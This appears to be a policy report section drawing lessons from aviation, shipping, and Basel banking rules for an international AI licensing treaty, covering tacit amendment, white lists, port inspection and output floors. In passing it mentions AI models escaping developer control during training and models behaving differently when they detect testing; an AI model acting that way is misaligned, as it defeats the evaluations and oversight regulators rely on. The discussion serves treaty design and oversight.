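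However, notifying other countries of a missing safety test does not make up for the test. Aviation can tolerate many departures from its standards because a pilot or an aircraft has to cross a border before it can endanger people in another country, and that country can refuse entry. Singapore can make up for a missing training flight by not letting the pilot fly abroad. A government could similarly ban the sale of an AI model that had skipped a test abroad, but the ban would not protect its citizens if thieves copied the weights, criminals used the model against them over the internet, or the model escaped its developer's control during training. Article 38 also lets each state judge what is necessary, so under a similar rule for AI, the few countries with frontier developers could opt out of the standards that matter most for them.

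Drafters could therefore ask of each criterion whether other states would be able to protect themselves once they knew about a departure. Stricter national rules pass easily. The others might divide as follows:

| Licensing criterion | Could a state depart after giving notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format and exact deadline of incident reports | Yes | Other regulators can still use a report that arrives a day late or on a different form. |
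| Choice of evaluator | Yes, if the state can show that its method is as rigorous | Government testers inside a company might do the job as well as an outside firm. |
| Duty to report serious incidents | No | Other states cannot respond to an incident they never hear about. |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No | Notice of a missing test tells nobody what the model can do. |
| Minimum security for model weights | No | Thieves can take stolen weights anywhere, and the notice might help them choose a target. |

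For the last three, an AI treaty could follow Article 12 and allow no departures. Where it does allow them, it could improve on Article 38 by requiring a state to give reasons for each departure and set an expiry date, after which the state would have to justify the departure again or drop it.

Some notices should also stay confidential. When ICAO proposed in 2013 to make information on differences more widely available, it excluded the annex on aviation security, presumably because a public list of weaknesses would help attackers. An AI treaty would need the same exception for reports that a state had missed a deadline for securing model weights.

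## Shipping: common minimum standards that bind unless states object

Shipping treaties give states less room to depart from common standards than aviation does. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees more than 50 of them. Under these treaties, the state where a ship is registered (its flag state) certifies the ship and its officers. A flag state can refuse a new technical standard only before a deadline. If it refuses, other countries may stop accepting its certificates on that subject.

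### How a safety amendment becomes binding

The main safety treaty, IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974), had 162 parties by May 2016. Its annex contains the technical rules on matters such as hull construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Article VIII, which South Africa reproduces in its *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), lets governments amend most of the annex by tacit acceptance:

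1. A government sends a proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every SOLAS party may take part, including any that do not belong to IMO.
3. The parties vote. Adoption needs two-thirds of those present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
4. A period for objections begins. It lasts two years unless the parties set a different period by a two-thirds vote, and it cannot be shorter than one year.
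5. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object. It also fails if the objectors' merchant fleets add up to at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' internal volume.
6. If it survives, it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected. A party that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year by giving notice before that date.

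The parties used this procedure for changes to the rules on life-saving equipment. The resolution in the UK government's *Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) gave states until 1 July 2015 to object and set the changes' entry into force for 1 January 2016.

The previous version of SOLAS, from 1960, required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment formally. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. The number of acceptances needed also rose as more states joined, which made widely adopted treaties harder to update. Governments eventually had to put the amendments into a new convention in 1974. Amendments to other treaties from that period also failed to take effect, and i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* still lists a change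 to the convention on how heavily ships may be loaded as "Not yet in force".

Under the old procedure, a government could hold up an amendment by doing nothing. Silence now counts as consent, as in aviation, and amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Governments must still formally accept changes to the main articles of SOLAS.

If a state objects, the other parties no longer have to recognise its certificates on the subject of the amendment, so its ships may have trouble in foreign ports. A state that only takes the one-year exemption keeps full recognition. This is a better arrangement for AI than aviation's open-ended right to depart, because it gives a slow but willing state extra time and puts a state that refuses permanently at a disadvantage.

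Two details of Article VIII would need changing. Amendments on the structure of ships normally apply only to new ships, which makes sense for steel hulls. A new security rule for model weights would have to cover existing models too, since thieves can steal those just as easily. Amendments also take at least 18 months from vote to entry into force. An AI treaty could cut this to a few months, though national regulators would need those months to change their own rules.

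The tonnage rule would be more awkward to copy. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a state's share of tonnage is probably its share of the world's AI computing power. The United States and China hold most of that power, so together they could block any amendment, and the United States might be able to do so alone. Either could refuse to be bound by an amendment anyway, but a computing-power rule would also let them stop other states from adopting it.

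### How seafarers' certificates lost their meaning

The closest precedent for an AI licensing treaty is the Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), under which states license ships' officers to common minimum standards. Delegates from 72 countries negotiated it in 1978. Until then, each government had set its own standards, usually without considering those of other countries. The convention entered into force in April 1984, and by 1997 it had 114 parties with about 95% of the world's merchant tonnage.

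Some of the 1978 criteria were easy to check. The master of a ship under 200 tons on coastal voyages had to be at least 20 years old, with at least 12 months' service as an officer in charge of a watch. But the master also had to satisfy the national maritime authority that he or she had "adequate knowledge" of a list of subjects, and the convention let each authority decide what was adequate. The convention used the phrase "to the satisfaction of the Administration" in many places.

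IMO's *The new STCW Convention* (1997) says that by the late 1980s the convention was "gradually losing credibility as its acceptance widened". States interpreted the standards in very different ways, and many failed to enforce them, so a certificate was no longer reliable evidence that an officer was competent. IMO considered the standards' lack of precision the main cause. Another was the convention's heavy reliance on officers learning at sea, which smaller crews and shorter stops in port had made less effective.

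The convention had almost universal membership, but its standards were so general that every party could claim to meet them. An AI treaty built on general objectives, such as a duty to protect model weights "adequately", could fail in the same way.

### The 1995 revision

In May 1993 the Maritime Safety Committee made a full review of the convention a priority. IMO hired consultants to draft the text, which allowed the conference to meet in the summer of 1995 instead of about 1998. Governments rewrote the technical annex but left the main articles alone, because changing the articles would have required formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. The new annex entered into force by tacit acceptance on 1 February 1997. Until 2002, states could still issue certificates under the old rules to people who had started training before August 1998.

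Most of the detail went into a new STCW Code, which has a mandatory part and a guidance part. The mandatory part sets out each competence in a table with four columns. The first column names the competence, such as "establish watchkeeping arrangements and procedures" for masters and chief mates of larger ships. The second lists what the candidate must know, which in this case includes the international rules for preventing collisions. The third gives the ways to demonstrate the competence, such as an examination combined with approved service at sea or approved simulator training. The fourth gives the criteria for judging the candidate.

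The tables still leave a lot to judgement. In this example, the watch arrangements must comply with international rules "so as to ensure the safety of navigation", and the state decides which simulators to approve. But examiners in different countries now have to look for the same skills and accept the same kinds of evidence, which the 1978 text did not require.

An AI treaty could use a similar layout. For instance, a row on cyberattacks could state the ability to test for, the tools and time the testers must give the model, the evidence the developer must submit, and the result that would rule out a licence. Keeping the rows up to date would be the difficult part, because AI models' abilities may change from one year to the next, while the skills a ship's officer needs stay much the same.

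### The list of compliant countries

The 1995 revision also gave IMO a role in checking on governments, which no earlier convention had done. By 1 August 1998 each party had to send IMO details of its licensing authority, laws, courses, examinations and procedures for approving training. Panels of experts assessed the material, and the Maritime Safety Committee used their findings to draw up a list, usually known as the white list, of countries that gave the convention "full and complete effect".

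The first list came out in December 2000 with 71 countries and one associate member of IMO (MarineLink, *71 Countries Make IMO's Initial STCW White List*). Certificates from unlisted countries remained valid, but foreign port inspectors were expected to inspect those countries' ships more closely, and listed flag states could turn away their seafarers. This probably encouraged governments to complete their submissions. Less than a year later the list had grown to 102 states (MarineLink, *STCW List of Confirmed Parties Expanded*, 2001), and by 2019 it had 130.

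So few states fail that an employer learns little from seeing a state on the list. The experts also assess what governments submit about themselves, which may differ from what happens in a training college. Denmark argued early on that the list would be meaningless unless IMO drew up a completely new one at fixed intervals. In 2002 the committee agreed to update it every five years (IMO, *Procedures for regular updating of the list of confirmed STCW Parties*, 2002).

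The convention requires the committee to keep on its white list only countries that continue to show compliance. The committee "has never implemented" that rule, according to the secretariat's own paper, IMO's *Communication of information in accordance with the 1978 STCW Convention, as amended* (2019). The secretariat calculated that applying the rule would leave only 54 of the 130 countries on the list. Nautilus Federation's *IMO Member States risk white list status* (2019) lists the United Kingdom, Norway, the Netherlands, Panama and the Bahamas among those that would be removed.

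The shorter list would mostly have shown which governments did their paperwork on time, so it was not evidence that 76 countries were training their seafarers badly. The secretariat removed countries whose follow-up reports were missing, or had arrived late and were still with the experts. Some states had complained that the experts were slow. North Korea and Tanzania would have stayed on the list, although European inspectors detain Tanzanian ships more often than almost any others.

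IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025) reports that in February 2025 governments recognised that the system for checking compliance was "not sustainable in the long-term". They also heard of more than 150 cases of fraudulent certificates detected in 2023 and 2024. Governments now plan to merge the checks with IMO's general audits of its member states. According to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee*, they are considering replacing the simple pass with grades, which would make the list more informative, but also lengthening the cycle from five years to nine.

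IMO ordered a review of the standards in April 2022, and governments expect to adopt the changes to the code in late 2030, according to the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review*. Tacit acceptance shortens the period after the vote, but not the eight years of drafting before it. An AI treaty would need a small technical body that could propose changes to one criterion at a time.

### Flags of convenience and private surveyors

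A shipowner can usually choose which country to register a ship in. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its own to foreign owners in 1948. Such registers can offer lower taxes, cheaper crews and less scrutiny. Critics call them flags of convenience, especially where the state has weak oversight. International law requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state, but this has done little to restrict owners' choice. Registers earn fees from each ship, so a government has a reason to be lenient with owners who could move their ships to another register.

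SOLAS allows flag states to authorise non-governmental bodies to survey ships for them. Many do, and they mostly use classification societies, which are private organisations, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, that write engineering rules for ships and check that ships meet them. They give a small country access to expertise it could not afford to employ. However, the shipowner normally chooses the society, pays its fees and can switch to a competitor.

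The Paris MoU, a group of European and Canadian maritime authorities that coordinates port inspections, rated the performance of 11 societies as high, 18 as medium and 3 as low. But its *Port State Control* (2026) also reports that inspectors attributed more serious defects to the societies in 2025, and that the quality of some measurably declined.

An AI treaty that let private evaluators test models would create the same conflict of interest. Drafters could reduce it by having the regulator choose the evaluator, even if the developer paid. They could also copy the Paris MoU and publish how often each evaluator missed a problem that someone else later found.

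### Inspection in foreign ports

Port state control is the main check on a lax flag state. Port officials can board a visiting ship, examine its certificates and, if they have clear grounds for doubt, inspect the ship itself. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes the problem. Under STCW, they must also treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than ships from members. IMO considers this one reason so many states joined, since staying out did not exempt their ships.

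In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18%. They also banned ships from their ports 19 times. The detention rate fell from almost 3.9% in 2016 and 2017 to just under 3% in 2019, but has since risen above its earlier level. Inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The trade website LMITAC (2026) reports 1,255 detentions there, or about 3.5% of inspections.

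The Paris MoU puts flags on a white, grey or black list according to their results over three years. The flags below include the three with the most inspections and the three with the worst results:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
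| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

### Whether common standards stopped a race to lax registers

The worst registers have not grown to dominate shipping in the Paris MoU's region, which suggests that shipowners don't simply look for the weakest oversight. From 2023 to 2025, the ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and about 20% of detentions. The big open registers do much better, although the white list is not very demanding. Panama is on it despite a detention rate well above the average.

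Elizabeth DeSombre reached a similar conclusion in *Flagging Standards* (2006), a study of safety, environmental and labour rules at sea. She described a race to the middle, in which new registers often begin with low standards to attract ships, then raise them when a bad reputation exposes those ships to port inspections and other forms of exclusion. Their standards still tend to stay below those of the traditional maritime countries.

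There is also evidence that inspections improve individual ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of defects typically fell by more than half by the next inspection. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the Tokyo MOU credits its inspections with a falling accident rate in its region and cites a strong correlation between accidents and detentions. This evidence is weaker because ships' equipment and designs improved over the same years.

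This evidence does not separate the effect of the common standards from that of the inspections, but the two probably work only in combination. The early history of STCW suggests that standards achieve little if they are vague and nobody outside the flag state checks them, and inspectors need a common standard to justify detaining a foreign ship.

The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships also avoid inspection by passing through its members' waters without calling at a port. Both it and the Tokyo MOU report problems with ships that use false flags or fraudulent papers. A bad place on a list does little to deter owners who have given up on legitimate trade.

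The nearest thing to a port for AI is a market. A country could test foreign models before letting companies sell access to them, and apply the same rules to models from countries outside the treaty. Developers that wanted customers there would then have a reason to prefer a respected licence. But such tests, like a ban on sales, would come too late to prevent a theft or an accident during training. They would also do little about a model that anyone could download for free.

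An owner can change a ship's flag with paperwork, but a frontier developer needs huge data centres, specialised chips and a reliable power supply. For now, this limits the number of countries that could become an AI flag of convenience. This constraint would matter less if a developer could rent computing power abroad and keep its staff at home.

### Goal-based standards for ship construction

For the hulls of large ships, IMO has tried a middle course between detailed international rules and national discretion. Classification societies had traditionally decided how strong a hull must be, while also competing for shipowners' business. In 2010 IMO adopted goal-based construction standards for oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long. They apply to ships ordered since July 2016 and have five levels:

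1. **Goals.** A ship must be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life if its operators run and maintain it properly.
2. **Functional requirements.** These make the goals more specific. The design life must be at least 25 years, for example, and the hull must be able to withstand conditions in the North Atlantic.
3. **Verification.** Auditors appointed by IMO check whether a set of construction rules meets the first two levels.
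4. **Detailed rules.** Classification societies write these, down to the thickness of the steel.
5. **Industry standards.** Shipbuilders and others apply their own codes of practice and quality systems.

IMO sets the first three levels, and private organisations supply the other two. In May 2016 the Maritime Safety Committee confirmed that the rules of 12 classification societies conformed. The main difference from the 1978 seafarer convention, which also set broad objectives, is that a body other than the flag state decides whether the detailed rules are good enough.

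A treaty could handle the security of model weights the same way. The goal might be to stop outsiders from stealing a frontier model. A functional requirement could name the attackers a developer must be able to keep out, such as a well-funded criminal group. Standards bodies or national regulators would write the detailed rules on access, hardware and staff, and international auditors would check those rules. The rules could then change as attackers improved, without a treaty amendment each time. For this to work, the auditors would have to be able to review a change within weeks, whereas IMO took six years to get from adopting its standards to confirming the first rules.

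The method would work less well for dangerous capabilities. Engineers can calculate the force of a North Atlantic wave on a hull and compare their results with more than a century of shipwrecks, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of tests will reveal everything a new model can do. An auditor could therefore confirm that the tests were sensible and still have little idea whether they met the goal.

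## Banking: common capital numbers without a treaty

Regulators in most financial centres hold banks to the same minimum capital ratio, which they agreed on without a treaty. But for years they let large banks estimate much of their own risk, so the same ratio could require very different amounts of capital. An AI treaty that set a common pass mark for safety tests could face a similar problem, since judging whether a test has measured a danger properly is harder in AI than in banking.

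### A committee with no legal powers

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank regulators that meets in Basel, Switzerland. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF. In its charter, the Committee acknowledges that its decisions "do not have legal force" and that it relies on its members' commitments.

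The members negotiate a standard, publish it and then put it into their national law. In the United States, three agencies propose rules, collect public comments and issue a final version. The EU passes a regulation that applies directly and a directive that each member state turns into national law. No parliament has to ratify an international agreement, and a country that adopts the standard late or leaves part of it out does not breach a treaty.

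Even so, many countries outside the committee have adopted its standards, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out. One likely reason is that investors and foreign regulators judge banks by these capital ratios, and regulators also use them to decide whether to let a foreign bank open a branch.

Regulators in the few countries with frontier AI developers could form a similar committee while their governments are still negotiating a treaty. But bank regulators already had the power to license banks when they formed theirs. An AI regulator without the power to license developers could agree to a common standard but would be unable to impose it.

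### What the 8% ratio measures

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in and the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio compares it with the bank's assets, adjusted for risk:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

To get the denominator of its capital ratio, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. The first Basel accord, in 1988, gave most loans to companies a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50%, and the debt of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 0%. It set the minimum ratio at 8%. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan, $4 for a $100 mortgage, and none for an OECD government bond.

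These weights were crude, since a loan to a thriving company needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling one. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks use internal models if their regulator approved. A bank could estimate from its own records how likely each borrower was to default and how much it would lose if that happened, and a formula turned the estimates into a risk weight. This was more precise in principle, but a bank with lower estimates needed less capital and had more money to lend or pay out, which gave it a reason to underestimate its risks.

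After the financial crisis of 2008, the committee produced Basel III. It kept the 8% minimum, required more of it to be shareholders' money, and added buffers above the minimum. The final part of the package, from 2017, limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Under this "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standardized weights would give.

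Suppose a bank's loans come to 700 under the standardized weights and 300 under its internal model. The minimum capital then depends on the method:

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized weights | 700 | 56 |
| Internal model | 300 | 24 |
| Internal model with the output floor | 0.725 × 700 = 507.5 | 40.6 |

If the bank has 40.6 of capital, it can report a ratio of 13.5% using its own model, 8% with the floor, or 5.8% with the standardized weights. Its loans and capital are the same in each case, but it comfortably meets the minimum ratio using its own model and falls below it with the standardized weights.

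The gap is large at real banks too. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, collected data on 29 of the world's biggest banks. For the median bank among those in Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the EU's banking union, risk-weighted assets were 28% of total assets at the end of 2025. They would have been 44% under fully standardized weights, but only 32% with the 72.5% floor, so the floor closes about a quarter of the gap.

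### The 2013 test with the same borrowers

Banks can have different average risk weights because some lend to riskier customers. To separate this effect from differences in how banks measure risk, the committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same set of governments, banks and companies. It also analysed supervisory data from more than 100 major banks.

In the wider data, most of the variation came from differences in what the banks owned. But the Basel Committee's press release *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that the exercise with common borrowers also showed a measurement problem. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outliers, this could move the reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark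 of 10%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

For two banks with the same capital, a range from 8% to 12% means that one has calculated 50% more risk-weighted assets than the other from the same kind of lending.

The estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. The committee thought a lack of data might be part of the reason, because the borrowers in the exercise rarely default and banks had few past losses to learn from. Regulators who want to estimate the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe have even less data.

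### National discretions and departures

The Basel standards deliberately leave some decisions to each country. One is the size of the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can use in a downturn. The rate is normally between 0 and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Baudino and colleagues note that China, Japan and the United States have never activated the buffer. Supervisors can also demand more capital from a particular bank. British and EU supervisors set explicit amounts, whereas Japanese supervisors prefer to discuss their expectations with the banks.

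Countries may also be stricter. China requires common equity, the most reliable form of capital, of at least 5% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 4.5% under Basel III. Switzerland does not let its biggest banks count certain long-term debt as capital. Some discretions allow looser rules instead. For example, a country may let its banks apply a lower risk weight to its government's debt in its own currency.

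Headline ratios are therefore a poor guide to strictness. With buffers and binding add-ons, the biggest British banks had to meet an average ratio of 16.24% at the end of 2025, compared with 11.95% for the biggest Chinese banks. But risk-weighted assets were 26% of total assets at the British banks and 55% at the Chinese banks. Multiplying the two figures gives required capital of about 4.3% of total assets in Britain and 6.6% in China. Some of that difference probably reflects riskier lending in China, but the data cannot show how much. Baudino and colleagues also found signs that regulators who allow lower risk weights compensate by requiring higher ratios.

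A country can also fall short of the standard itself. When the committee assessed the EU's rules in 2014, it judged them "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades. The EU had exempted many derivatives contracts with companies, governments and pension funds from a capital charge, and had let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses and EU governments. The committee could publish its verdict but not enforce it, and the EU kept the derivatives exemption in its later rules.

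### The output floor in late 2026

By October 2025 the output floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, as the Basel Committee (2025) reported. However, they are introducing it at different speeds. The last column below applies each country's floor to the loans in the earlier example, on the assumption that the bank's model gives 300 everywhere:

| Jurisdiction | Output floor | Minimum capital for the example loans |
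|---|---|---|
| China | 72.5% since January 2024 | 40.6 |
| Canada | Paused at 67.5% since February 2025 | 37.8 |
| Japan | 50% from March 2024, rising to 72.5% by March 2029 | 28 at first, 40.6 by 2029 |
| EU banking union | 50% from January 2025, rising to 72.5% by 2030 | 28 at first, 40.6 by 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Starts in January 2027, reaching 72.5% in 2030 | 24 until the start, 40.6 by 2030 |
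| United States | None proposed; large banks would have to use standardized weights for loans | 56 |

The EU has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025. It has put off the new rules on trading risks until January 2027, and some temporary relief from the output floor will last until the end of 2032.

The United States has taken longer. A 2023 proposal would have substantially raised capital requirements for the largest banks, but the agencies withdrew it in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). By the time they made new proposals, officials had come to think that parts of the post-crisis regime "may warrant recalibration", according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports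 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the final rules were close. The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, expects the board to vote on 10 December.

The March proposals omit Basel III's output floor, but they would bar the largest banks from using internal models for loans at all, which is stricter than a floor of 72.5%. Large American banks already have to meet requirements under both methods, and the standardized one is usually more demanding. An auditor who checked only whether American law contained the floor would see a clear departure from Basel III and miss these stricter requirements. The banks could still use their models for trading risks, however, with no floor.

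Delay in one large country has also made others hesitate. Canada paused its floor to consider other countries' timetables. The same could easily happen with AI standards if the United States or China held back. A treaty with a fixed starting date would at least make it harder for the other parties to wait.

### Whether common rules spread common mistakes

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that harmonization can make the whole financial system more dangerous. In her view, the Basel rules encouraged banks around the world to follow similar strategies, so an error by the regulators contributed to a global crisis. For example, the rules treated mortgages and highly rated securities backed by them as fairly safe, so a bank could hold more of them for the same capital. Many banks in different countries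 did so before the American housing market collapsed.

Romano also doubts that regulators can know the best rules in advance, because finance changes too quickly. She would keep the Basel standards but let a country propose a departure. Other regulators would review the proposal before allowing it, monitor its effects, and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the global system. This is stricter than aviation, where a state can depart from the standards without anyone's approval.

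Supporters of common standards can reply that Basel sets only a minimum, so a country that spots a mistake can demand more capital. This only partly answers Romano, because raising the overall capital ratio does not correct a mistaken risk weight. If the weight for mortgages is too low, banks still have a reason to favour mortgages. The country would have to correct that weight, and its banks would complain that foreign competitors did not face the same rule.

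Supporters of a common minimum can also argue that without one, governments might compete to weaken their rules. Baudino and colleagues write that the common baseline "prevents a competitive race to the bottom", but they state this as background without testing it, and they work for the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. The worry is still reasonable, because a bank that needs less capital can usually lend more cheaply, which gives governments a reason to relax the rules for their own banks.

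A better reply is that regulators can use two measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Basel III added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however risky they are judged to be. On its own, this rule would encourage banks to hold risky assets, but it still works when everyone has underestimated the same risk. The United States and Canada had national versions long before the Basel Committee adopted one, which supports Romano's view that national experiments are useful.

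Romano's objection also applies to AI, perhaps with more force. If every regulator used the same tests, developers would prepare their models for those tests, and every regulator could miss the same danger. Common minimum criteria should therefore leave regulators free to add their own tests and to keep some of them secret from developers. Giving up the common tests would be worse, since a country with weak tests could license a model that endangered everyone else.

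### Why a common pass mark is not enough for AI

The result of a dangerous-capability test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the work that testers put into drawing out what a model can do. They can give it better instructions, software tools, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. Suppose a treaty refused a licence to any model that could complete more than 20 out of 100 hacking tasks. One model might produce all of these invented results:

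| How the developer tests the model | Tasks completed | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task, no tools | 8 | Yes |
| Ten attempts, with standard hacking tools | 17 | Yes |
| Ten attempts, with tools and extra training | 34 | No |

A developer that wants a licence has a strong reason to choose the first method, just as a bank has a reason to prefer a model that gives low risk weights. The developer could do this without lying. Two countries could also enforce the same pass mark faithfully and still end up with very different standards.

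In the 2013 study, banks did much worse at estimating levels than at ranking. AI evaluators might likewise agree fairly well that one model is better at hacking than another, but disagree about whether either is above the limit, which is what a regulator has to decide. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, whereas a loan stays the same however a bank assesses it.

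### What an output floor for AI could look like

By analogy with banking, a treaty could limit how far a developer's own tests count in its favour. A technical annex would set out a standard method of elicitation, including the tools, number of attempts, computing budget and extra training. The regulator would choose an evaluator to apply this method to every model. The developer could still submit its own results, but they could not lower the official score below the standard method's result.

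Drafters should not copy the 72.5% floor. The discount makes some sense in banking, because the standardized weights are deliberately cautious and regulators want to reward banks for measuring risk more precisely. But discounting a model's test score does not make its capabilities less dangerous. If a model completed 26 tasks under the standard method, a 72.5% floor would allow an official score of about 19, and the model would be licensed despite failing the test. Using the higher of the two results would be safer, much as American regulators make banks meet the more demanding of two capital requirements.

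The standard method could be too weak. Standardized risk weights tend to overstate the risk of a good loan, but an AI test is more likely to understate what a model can do, because users may discover better techniques after the model is released. The annex would therefore need frequent updates and a pass mark well below the level experts consider dangerous. Developers should also have to report any of their own results that are worse than the official one.

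An AI treaty could also borrow the idea behind the leverage ratio. It could require every licence-holder to protect its model weights to a basic level, even if the model did well in all the tests. Some developers would pay for protection they turned out not to need, but the requirement would not depend on anyone having measured the model correctly.

Regulators could find out how serious the measurement problem is before they agree on a pass mark. They could give the same few AI models to evaluators in several countries, let each use its usual methods, and publish the spread of results. The Basel Committee published its comparison of banks' loan models nine years after Basel II, when banks had built their businesses around those models and had a lot to lose from a change.

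## Deciding how strict the treaty should be and how many states it needs

Strict licensing criteria protect people better, but fewer states may accept them. Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth (how much a treaty demands) and breadth (how many states join), and they disagree about how often it arises. For an AI treaty, whether the United States and China join matters more than the total number of states that do.

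### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaty promises, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that punishment was mostly unnecessary. They thought states broke treaties mainly because the text was unclear, they lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed. They therefore considered discussion, practical help and openness the best remedies.

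Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose their treaties and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms the school orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds few both in her own district, which cut rehearsals, and in a rival district that didn't, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less practice may have picked easier music.

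Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A strict-sounding treaty can be shallow by this definition. For example, the SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%, which was close to what both sides had planned. An AI treaty that required only the tests developers already run would have excellent compliance but change almost nothing.

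Deeper treaties also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both benefit if both cut their tariffs, but each benefits more by cheating while the other complies. The only punishment for cheating is that the victim returns to high tariffs. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, and beyond about 37% even permanent punishment doesn't deter it.

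The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to AI too. The more time and money developers must spend on a licence, the more a government can gain by quietly waiving the conditions. AI may be a harder case than trade, because a government that expected a lasting military advantage from one secret training run would care little about losing the treaty's benefits afterwards.

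The historical evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that two late Cold War treaties, on intermediate-range and strategic missiles, made real cuts without enforcement provisions. They doubt that these treaties show enforcement is unnecessary, since the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. Their example of oil tankers is more useful for drafters. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil at sea as the rules allowed. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect despite the expense. Inspectors could check the equipment in port, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. An AI treaty could likewise set stricter rules for things inspectors can see, such as the security hardware in a data centre.

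### Admitting states one at a time

One way to get a deeper treaty is to leave out the states that would often break it. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) developed this idea into a strategy of admitting states in an order based on their preferences.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) illustrates the idea with eleven states ordered from most to least ambitious. They vote on a single policy for every member. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, the sixth state gets the policy it wants, because it is in the middle. If only the five most ambitious states join at first, the third state is in the middle and the policy is much stricter. The members can admit the other states later, as they become more willing.

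This depends on every member having to follow the same policy. It also treats states like voters in a parliament, who must accept a decision even if they lose. Gilligan points out that a state on the losing side can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

### Why the trade-off shrinks when duties differ

Gilligan mainly objects to the single policy. Suppose two states want to clean up a shared sea and a third is reluctant. Letting the first two pollute more won't persuade the third, which wants a generous limit for itself and strict limits for its neighbours. All three can gain from a treaty that gives the reluctant state a looser limit, as long as it still has to cut its pollution.

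His formal model has one state propose a treaty with a separate limit for each member. Every state it invites must accept, or negotiations continue. If a member later cheats, the others punish it by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. In his numerical example, four states would each produce 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would produce 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces this to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third. If the other four form a treaty without the fifth, the total is about 3.5. The four also pollute more than they would in the larger treaty, because they have less to gain from one another's cuts.

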